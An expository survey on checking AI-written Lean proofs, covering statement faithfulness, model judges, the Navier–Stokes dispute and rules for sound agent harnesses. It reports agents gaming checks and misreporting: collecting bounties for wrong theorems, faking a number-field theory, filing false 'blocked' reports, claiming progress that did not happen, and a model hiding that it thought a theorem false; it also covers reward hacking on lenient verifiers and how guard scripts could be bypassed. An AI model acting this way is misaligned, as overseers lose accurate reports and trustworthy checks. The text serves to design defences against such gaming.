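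Although the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, a reader can check that the right theorem was proved without reading much. Mathlib already contains a statement of the theorem that the library's maintainers have checked, so the reader can compare the proved statement with that one.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. It lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of these, so Axiom Math's statement takes them from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The 5,600 crucial lines are only about 2% of what the file imports, but they are full of specialised constructions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

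He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom Math's system proved it. The misstated Fermat theorem has no proof because the error made it false. Similarly, if the code defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition accidentally admitted many extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove, so somebody still has to check the definitions for that kind of error.

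The formalization of the Hodge conjecture lacks even this evidence, because it is a proposed statement for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures and comes with no proof. Most of its 10,000 lines define objects that Mathlib doesn't yet have, such as the cycle class map, which connects the algebraic and topological sides of the conjecture. If those lines contain an error, an agent that later proves the statement could get credit for solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics without having solved it.

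Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, proposed a routine for this kind of reading. A reader traces the definitions behind the main theorem, copies the theorem statement and those definitions into a separate template project with `sorry` in place of every proof, and reads the template. Automatic tools then check that the full project matches the template. Rute's example was an AI-written proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, whose statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib.

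For definitions that are hard to judge by reading, Rute suggests test theorems, an approach borrowed from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier Lean project. The reader writes down facts that should be true of the intended object, ideally enough to determine it uniquely, and an AI can supply the proofs. A test that 3 is not even would have failed with the empty definition of `IsEven`, which was true of every number.

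Lu and colleagues did a full audit of this kind for their theorem from quantum complexity theory. Their team and one of the authors of the original paper read the main theorem and all the definitions behind it, down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and extra hypotheses. (Trellis requires a similar human review before its agents start on the Lean proofs.)

Experts can check the formal statement of a famous conjecture once, and everyone can then reuse it. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute (2025) in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, pointed out that an ordinary theorem in a preprint is considerably harder to handle systematically. Even with a cooperative author, an average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the one in the paper.

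### People, back-translation and model judges

The people who know the mathematics often can't read the code. Asaf Karagila is a set theorist with a long-standing interest in the Partition Principle, which OpenAI's model showed does not imply the axiom of choice. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026), he writes that he looked at the paper presenting the proof and found it muddled, but skipped the Lean code because it was enormous and he knows little Lean. A Lean expert could read the code but might miss a subtle error about models of set theory.

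Even qualified readers disagree about whether a Lean statement matches the original. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people independently graded Lean versions of university-level statements. On a random sample of 59, agreement ranged from 76% to 91% depending on the pair of reviewers. One of the hardest cases, from a separate set of translations, was the claim that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a direct translation, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

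Zhang and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that accepts a translation if it compiles and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10. The rule matched the human majority on 54 of the 59 translations. Its approvals were more reliable than its rejections. The majority agreed with 44 of 46 approvals but only 10 of 13 rejections.

They then applied the rule to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of 227 statements, but only 57.7% also passed the rule. People reviewed all the translations that compiled but failed the rule and confirmed that most were wrong. Those confirmed errors made up 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures, so counting compiled statements would have overstated this agent's success by at least 23.8 points.

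With better translators, most of the rejections by the judge, GPT-5.2, are false alarms. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it translated itself without tools. Two newer models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found only 4 real errors. The review probably misses about one error in six, so the true number is probably about 5.

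The arithmetic is the same as in medical screening. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. For 1,000 translations:

| Bad translations | Rejected by the judge | Of these, really bad | Bad ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 340 | 270 | 30 |
| 10 | 108 | 9 | 1 |

In the second case a person has to read 108 rejections to find nine errors, and one error still gets through. Most of that reading is wasted, but it is far less than reading all 1,000.

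A 10% miss rate may be optimistic. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested several methods on statements with planted errors, such as a missing hypothesis or two quantifiers in the wrong order. With each method set to wrongly flag about 3% of sound statements, back-translation into English caught 58.9% of the errors, and a language model that compared the Lean directly with the original caught 63.3%.

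Their own method caught 89.6% of the planted errors. It generates claims that should or shouldn't follow from the original statement, then uses Lean to test whether they follow from the formal one. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it generates claims to expose the four kinds of error they planted. But its judgments also matched those of experts more closely than the language model's judgments did on 384 model-written translations with no planted errors.

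Finding every fault in a statement is harder than judging whether it has one. Feng and colleagues, who reported the ProofNet case, asked eight models to match each part of a mathematical statement to its Lean code and mark any mismatch. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty items. It did so in 4.5% of items with two or more faults, which implies roughly 70% of items with just one. A project that asks a model for a list of faults once and fixes only those will therefore often leave others uncorrected.

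When the researchers withheld the surrounding text, some statements became ambiguous, and Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as ambiguous. This matters for textbook projects because a textbook may introduce a convention, such as Axler's F, many pages before the theorem that uses it.

Meta relied mainly on AI judges in a spring 2026 project that it presented as a formalisation of 26 textbooks, with 45,000 verified Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes some of what members of the Lean community found when they looked at the results soon afterwards. For one book, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. For the algebraic geometry book, Meta reported about 60%, but Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly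 the results already in Mathlib.

Two readers' findings about two of the 26 books show how badly a percentage can mislead when a model writes the statements and other models approve them, though two books are too few to give an error rate for the whole set. Model judges can help decide what to read first, but it is worth having a person read the target theorem whatever the judges report.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

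Bastounis and colleagues write mainly about a different gap, the one between a formal proof and the written proof it is meant to follow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a Lean repository. The theorem is that solutions can blow up in finite time, even when the external force is smooth. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the formalisation took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

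A simple example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When ChatGPT was asked to turn this faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. If an agent runs in a loop that stops when Lean accepts the proof, nothing requires it to follow the original argument, whether that argument is wrong or is sound but harder than another.

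They found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes code. One lemma in the paper concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions of the lemma are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

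Here C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F. The difference comes from how each proof handles the Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives of the result raises the exponent by m, and reversing N raises it by one more. That leaves |k|⁻³, and the sum of these terms over all nonzero pairs of integers is finite. The Lean proof starts with m + 5 derivatives and gets terms like |k|⁻⁴, whose sum is also finite.

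So the paper's argument for this estimate seems fine, and the mismatch doesn't suggest that the Lean code quietly fixes an error. The extra derivative is also available because the Lean lemma assumes F is smooth.

The second example is a bound on a pressure term, used to show that two solutions are the same. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a more elementary version of that theorem, but has to control an extra derivative and reaches a different bound.

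Bastounis and colleagues are right that Lean hasn't checked these steps as the paper presents them. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. A formal proof is a complete argument from the axioms, and the kernel checks it independently of the paper. If the Lean statement correctly expresses blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, the theorem is proved however many mistakes the paper contains.

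The dispute is therefore about what people may count as proved in Lean. OpenAI's repository supports counting one main theorem for Navier–Stokes and the lemmas the Lean code states, but it doesn't show that Lean has verified all 166 pages. Anyone who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate in other work would need to check the written argument or use five derivatives instead.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If there is no such n, r is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an n exists, even if it is given answers to the halting problem. Lean may accept the remark anyway,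 because Mathlib treats the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

This is a good warning about Mathlib's default values, but the theorem matters less in practice than it seems to. It rules out a translator that succeeds on every possible text, and a human referee has no general method for the textbook example either. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate, and the measured error rates are a better guide to that.

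### Proof as a social process

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to more than the translation. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. In their paper on OpenAI's October release, DeMillo and Lipton argue that hundreds of machine-written proofs overwhelm this process, because the proofs take almost no effort to produce but a great deal of human attention to assess. They think a Lean check conveys a single bit of information and no understanding.

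Of the questions they raise, the most relevant to a completion count is who checks the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids it should cover. Lean can't make that decision, but it does force whoever writes the statement to choose a definition before proving anything, so a critic can check whether the theorem includes frame-shaped solids.

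DeMillo and Lipton also argue that Lean itself is software that people must trust. The kernel bugs of July 2026 support this, but some of their other evidence is weaker. They take OpenAI's withdrawal of papers to show that the automated pipeline is fragile, but according to Buzzard's post on Xena, the three papers OpenAI had withdrawn because of a sign error were among those without Lean code. They also blame the second kernel's acceptance of the false Collatz proof on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the two kernels had different bugs.

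DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that a correct proof is useless if nobody can learn from it. Many mathematicians would agree that understanding matters more than a list of true statements, and a completion count can't measure understanding. But that doesn't make the theorem unproved. If the kernel accepts a proof and competent readers agree on what the statement means, people can rely on the result while they look for a better explanation. DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable machine artifact "fails to function as a proof at all", but no formal check could satisfy that sense of "proof".

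They end by challenging AI companies to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and defend its formal definitions to the audience. This would be a good test of a formal statement, whatever one thinks of their theory of proof, because specialists in the audience could argue about questions such as whether zero should count, even though they couldn't check 13 million lines of Lean.

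## Running agents so that only finished proofs earn credit

A group of specialists can question one theorem at a time, but an agent run can produce dozens of lemmas a day, so a program has to decide which ones count long before anyone reads them. Agents tend to produce more of whatever the program counts. In the Agent Hunt experiment, Brown and colleagues made this incentive explicit by paying agents play money for proofs.

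### Four agents and 45,000 tokens

The agents worked on the second part of Munkres's textbook, about 200 pages of algebraic topology, in Megalodon. To keep agents from earning bounties by weakening theorems, Brown and colleagues fixed the statements first. A single Claude Opus 4.6 agent wrote them without proofs, under rules against dummy definitions. After about eight hours, it reported no known problems with its version, which had 230 definitions and 393 theorems. The agent also estimated the effort each proof would take, and these estimates set the bounties, which totaled 45,000 tokens.

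Four agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave then competed for the money. Two ran on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and two on Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent could lock a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty, and would then collect the bounty even if another agent finished the proof. Agents could also offer their own bounties for lemmas they needed.

Between the evening of 16 February 2026 and the morning of 19 February, the file grew from about 19,000 lines to 121,000, at a cost of roughly $150. It grew by about 39,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for the single agent in Urban's topology run. Some agents used far more lines for their proofs than others, so the researchers had to normalize the line counts by converting the file to HTML and back to text.

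Offering bounties for proofs soon exposed weaknesses in the checking. An agent named Charlie ran the wrong version of Megalodon, committed wrong theorems and collected bounties for them. The researchers had to reset its balance by hand, and they also rewrote the guard script that agents ran before committing work. The first version read the file line by line and missed some violations. The new version reads it symbol by symbol, rejects changes to existing definitions and statements, and tracks which proofs end in `Qed` and which in `Admitted`.

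Finally, they changed Megalodon itself to block `Qed` for proofs with unproved dependencies, and added a list of permitted axioms. The list was necessary because the general topology that the proofs relied on was still unfinished, so a proof that earned `Qed` was complete only if the listed axioms were taken as given.

Agents could still have bypassed the guard script by skipping it or running an old version, because they ran it on their own copies and the shared repository did not enforce it. The researchers left it unenforced so that they could make coordinated changes to the file's structure.

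### What the bounties bought

Poorly set bounties wasted work even when the proofs were sound. Textbooks rarely print proofs of their exercises, so the estimates for exercises were misleading, and Charlie once wrote 800 lines for a bounty of 10 tokens. The researchers then told the agents to ignore exercises as far as possible.

The bounties worked better for the theorem that the fundamental group, which consists of loops in a space up to continuous deformation, is a group. The theorem's bounty was only 100 tokens because each estimate assumed that all earlier results were already proved. Seven supporting results, such as associativity, had bounties totaling another 1,045 tokens. Alice proved five of them and the final theorem, and Bob proved the other two. If a proof could have earned its bounty while relying on unproved results, an agent could have taken the 100 tokens first and left all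 seven as placeholders.

Competition also led to duplicated effort. Bob had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof of an exercise but already held the maximum of ten locks, so it couldn't reserve the exercise. Alice replaced Bob's proof with a complete one and collected the bounty. Alice's proof isn't in the paper's list of gap-free proofs longer than 400 lines, so it was either much shorter than Bob's or rested on something unproved.

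That list has 21 theorems, and the longest proof has 1,999 lines. Several longer proofs, including one of 6,132 lines, are missing because they depend on admitted lemmas. The best-known result excluded for this reason is the Brouwer fixed-point theorem (every continuous map from a closed disk to itself sends some point to itself).

The agents finished the Brouwer proof in three steps:

1. They proved in 2,390 lines that a circle around the origin can't shrink to a point without crossing the origin. (The paper says "the real plane", but it must mean the plane without the origin, since the circle shrinks easily in the whole plane.)
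2. They used this in a 3,729-line proof about vector fields on the disk.
3. They derived Brouwer's theorem from that in another 1,564 lines.

All 7,683 lines depend on the theorem that the fundamental group of the circle is isomorphic to the integers, which nobody had proved.

Brown and colleagues suspect that a bad definition was part of the reason. The file defined cosine and sine as some pair of continuous functions that satisfy the usual addition formulas, have squares summing to 1, and equal 1 and 0 at zero. But the constant functions 1 and 0 satisfy all these conditions. The usual proof uses cosine and sine to wrap the real line around the circle, so it can't work if they might be constant and send the whole line to a single point.

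None of the five definitions the agents introduced during the run was for sine or cosine, so the faulty definitions of these functions must have come with the starting file. The rules that prevented agents from weakening definitions also prevented them from repairing these two. The agents could have added correct versions under new names, but none did.

### The rules of a sound harness

Each rule in the table blocks a different shortcut.

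| Rule | What an agent could do without it |
|---|---|
| Freeze the target statement and the definitions behind it | Prove an easier theorem under the same name |
| Run the deciding build where the agent can't write | Pass with altered files or the wrong checker |
| Give credit only for recursive completion | Earn credit for a proof that rests on an admitted lemma |
| Allow no new axioms or imports | Assume the missing step, or import a file that redefines a symbol |
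| Stop only when the checker accepts the target or the budget runs out | End the run by declaring success |

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) applies most of these rules to agents that prove theorems in Rocq and Lean. The paper compares sets of tools for agents, so a false success could have made a bad set look useful. Its system first checks that the start of the file, including the imports and the statement, is unchanged. It then rejects axioms, unfinished proofs and extra imports in the agent's code. Finally, it compiles the file alone in a clean directory and uses Rocq's `Print Assumptions` to check the theorem's axioms against an approved list.

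When agents write their own definitions, the system rebuilds the whole project in an isolated directory, compiles a set of tests against it, and checks the axioms each test relies on. This can catch an empty definition only if a test depends on the missing content.

Viennot and colleagues say that agents sometimes try to cheat the harness, but they give no cheating rates. They do show that the import rule could reject valid proofs, because some of Rocq's standard automation needs an extra import. They kept the rule and loaded the automation in advance. Over two attempts at each of 244 competition problems, this change gained 99 successes and lost 5. Without it, anyone comparing scores might have blamed the agents for failures that the harness caused.

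The tools an agent uses can also be wrong. One such tool reported a goal as closed when a tactic had made no progress. The final check didn't rely on that tool's output, so the bug could waste an agent's time but could not make an unfinished proof count as a success.

An agent's editor can also enforce rules. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose editing tool lets each proving agent change only its assigned proof, the accompanying prose, and a small region for helper lemmas. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that shows why this matters, in which a sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. The supervising mathematician had to correct it, but comparing the result with a frozen copy of the target statement would also have caught the error.

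Long projects still need a way to repair bad intermediate statements. LeanMarathon gives this job to a separate agent, which can see the original paper. If a repair breaks an existing proof, the agent must replace the whole proof with a placeholder. This happened 12 times in the largest run. Each replacement raises the placeholder count, as it should, because the old proof no longer proves what the project needs. Trellis similarly reopens most approvals when a relevant statement changes.

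The LeanMarathon harness proved all seven of its target theorems, from two recent papers on Erdős problems, with no placeholders or added axioms. But its rules didn't keep agents from building a fake theory in a later attempt to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which needs number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents couldn't assume the missing results as axioms, so they represented a number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with made-up values. This passed every automatic check, but the run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy record didn't have. Because credit depended on proving the target theorem, the fake theory earned none, but a count of completed lemmas would have included it.

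Few projects start with all the rules they need. Lu and colleagues added an automatic axiom audit on 15 April 2026, after an omitted proof had made other results depend on `sorryAx`. One of their scanners for assumed steps at first only reported what it found. Running a new check in report-only mode is a reasonable way to find false alarms, but agents can still earn credit for work it flags.

### A stop rule that ignores the agent's word

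*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared an agent's claims of progress with measured results. The agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator that it couldn't access counted the sign-ups from a fixed group of artificial users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

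They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

| Who decides | Accepted changes that didn't help | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge model also rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the task was to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, the judge made no mistakes, but the agent's own report was still wrong half the time. The pilot was small, with three runs of six cycles for each method and task, so the exact percentages may not replicate. But the agent's report was the same whether or not its work had helped, so it would provide no information for deciding when to stop.

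Checking whether a proof is finished resembles the second task, because the evidence is in the files. A capable judge might do this well, but a clean build and an axiom check determine the answer directly.

When an agent tries to exit, LeanMarathon runs a script that checks whether the agent's work has passed the automatic checks and been merged into the main file. If the checks have failed, the script returns the error log and sends the agent back to work. The whole run ends when no placeholders remain and every check passes.

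The website experiment also shows that an automatic score can reward a bad change. The agent removed email verification, which raised sign-ups, and the simulator counted this as an improvement. The judge model flagged the change because it would only add unverified accounts. A proof harness has the same weakness if it measures the wrong thing, however precisely it does so.

### When the goal is false or the agent is stuck

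If a run can end only when the agent finds a proof or runs out of budget, an agent given a false statement has no honest way to succeed. Its instructions may make this worse. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tell their agent "NEVER give up" and "You can prove everything that will be given to you." This may encourage the agent to persist on hard problems, but the second sentence is untrue whenever a statement contains a mistake.

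Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document published in May 2025 that describes the model's tests and behaviour, includes an example from training. The model received a theorem to prove and concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem was false. It also reasoned that Lean would reject any proof of a false theorem. It then submitted a plausible-looking proof attempt without saying in its answer that the theorem was false. Taucher (2025) brought the example to the attention of Lean users in *System card*, and the developer of SafeVerify replied by asking readers to imagine a later model that knew how to fool the checker.

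The example comes from an old model and doesn't show how often this happens. Still, a harness can avoid the situation by accepting "this is false" as a result. Patel and colleagues do this in Lea, where `disproved` counts as a successful outcome. In their example, an author claims that if d divides n, then d ≤ n. The agent refutes it, because every number divides zero. The author adds the condition n ≥ 1, and the next run proves the corrected theorem.

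A machine-checked refutation should earn the same credit as a proof, unless the agent wrote the refuted lemma itself. Without this exception, an agent could earn credit by making up false lemmas and refuting them.

A report that an agent is stuck is harder to reward than a finished proof because the kernel can't check it. An early version of LeanMarathon let agents report a goal as blocked if they expected the proof to exceed a set number of lines. Agents exploited this by reporting goals that had no defect as too long. Zhang and colleagues then required a concrete defect, such as a false statement or a counterexample, and told agents that the length of a proof was not a valid reason to report a goal as blocked.

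Under the old rules, the run lasted about 12 days, and the agents filed 137 reports but proved none of their four targets. Under the new rules, the run finished in about three days, and the agents filed 16 reports, all describing real problems. One problem was a gap in the published proof, which assumed a growth condition in a case where the condition could fail.

The new stopping rule probably explains only part of the improvement. Only 14 of the 137 old reports cited the line limit. When the researchers changed the rule, they also gave the repair agent access to the original paper, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

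If an agent is stuck but has no counterexample, it is probably best to let it hand the goal back without penalty or reward. It should leave its partial proof and a record of the approaches it tried and exactly where it stopped. Another agent can then take over, or a person can decide whether the goal needs changing.

### What reviewer models are good for

A reviewer model can read such a report, and some harnesses also use one to inspect proofs. For example, in the agent built by Requena and colleagues, one model writes a proof and Lean compiles it. A script then rejects any proof that contains placeholders, added axioms or suggestion tactics such as `apply?`. Only a proof that passes both steps reaches the reviewer, which checks that the theorem statement is unchanged and looks for tricks the script missed. If the reviewer rejects the proof, the first model gets the feedback and tries again.

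This system proved 54.7% of the problems in PutnamBench using Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 50 rounds per problem. The experiments vary the feedback, memory, search tools and language model, so they don't isolate the reviewer's contribution.

The order of the checks is sensible, but other programs can do most of the reviewer's work more reliably. Comparator checks the statement and catches most of the tricks, and Requena and colleagues themselves suggest adding SafeVerify or lean4checker. A model is more useful for questions that no exact test can answer, such as whether a definition matches the textbook or whether a new lemma only renames an old assumption.

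Even there, the reviewer should be able to raise objections but not award credit, because an agent could otherwise gain by writing whatever the reviewer likes. With this limit, a mistaken approval lets through only work that the deterministic checks would have accepted anyway. A mistaken objection can still delay good work, as it did for more than a third of the real improvements on the website, so a person or a second reviewer should be able to overrule it.

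### Training on a weak check

The choice of check matters even more during reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model rewarded for exploiting a loophole in the check can keep exploiting it in every later project, whereas an agent that finds the loophole during one run may leave only a few false proofs.

*Verifier errors* here means cases where the scoring program accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition for when they make training harmful. Let p be the share of attempts that the program accepts, and q the share of those accepted attempts that are false. The share of attempts that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). It falls while the reward rises if

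p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 20% to 30%, while the share of accepted proofs that are false grows from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by half, but correct proofs fall from 18% of attempts to 15%. Someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

Experiments outside theorem proving show the same pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on an overly lenient checker with training on an exact one. The lenient checker reduced the true reward in every replication run, and in most runs the loss was statistically significant. The paper describes the verifiers used for mathematics and code as exact, which is fair for a kernel working as intended but not for every script that turns Lean's output into a reward.

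A better judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. The strong judge agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, and the weak one 76–82%. During training with the strong judge, the panel still rejected 15–21% of the points that judge newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science.

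Fixing a faulty checker after training doesn't change what the model has already learned. DeepSeek's small prover probably learned to exploit `apply?` because a faulty checker rewarded it for doing so, and it was still producing false proofs when Vamshi and Yang audited it more than a year after its release.

Comparator is slow for training, but it only needs to run on attempts that pass a fast check first. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 attempts in a batch pass the fast check, and Comparator takes 20 seconds per attempt. Running it on the whole batch would take about 56 hours of processor time, while running it on only those 100 would take 33 minutes. The model would earn its reward only after an attempt passed both checks. This works as long as the fast check rarely rejects valid proofs.

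### A model progress report

A progress report for a long run should take its figures from the checker wherever possible. Lea sets each lemma's status from the latest verification result, so nobody can mark a lemma as complete by hand. A separate status, `audited`, can be set only by a person who has read the statement. Lea removes this status if the statement or any project file it depends on changes.

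The following report uses the same idea. The project and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Previous week | This week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target theorem | Not proved | Not proved | Comparator, on a separate machine |
| Target statement and its 14 definitions | Read by two people | Unchanged | Named readers, with a file fingerprint |
| Results in the target's dependency graph, including the target | 112 | 120 | Dependency script |
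| Recursively complete | 78 | 81 | Clean build and axiom check |
| No placeholder of their own, but dependent on an admitted lemma | 27 | 33 | Clean build and axiom check |
| Containing a placeholder | 7 | 6 | Clean build |
| Status of the results with placeholders | 6 open, 1 stuck | 4 open, 1 stuck, 1 refuted | Kernel for the refutation, agent's notes for the rest |
| Results that depend on the refuted lemma | – | 19 | Dependency script |
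| Completed results that lost credit after a definition changed | 0 | 2 | Comparison with last week's build |
| Results outside the target's dependency graph | 41 | 64 | Dependency script, no credit given |
| Axioms behind the target | The three standard ones and `sorryAx` | Same | Axiom check |
| Agent's summary | "94% complete" | "95% complete, only routine gaps left" | Agent, no credit given |

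The agent's 95% figure measures direct completion: 114 of the 120 results have no placeholder of their own. Recursive completion is 67.5%, down from 69.6% the week before. Five more results became complete and two lost their credit, but the target turned out to depend on eight more results.

The refuted lemma is the most urgent item. Nineteen results, including the target theorem, depend on it, so proving the other five admitted lemmas would not finish the current proof. Someone has to correct the refuted lemma or find an argument that avoids it, and the supervisor may want to pause work on those 19 results until then.
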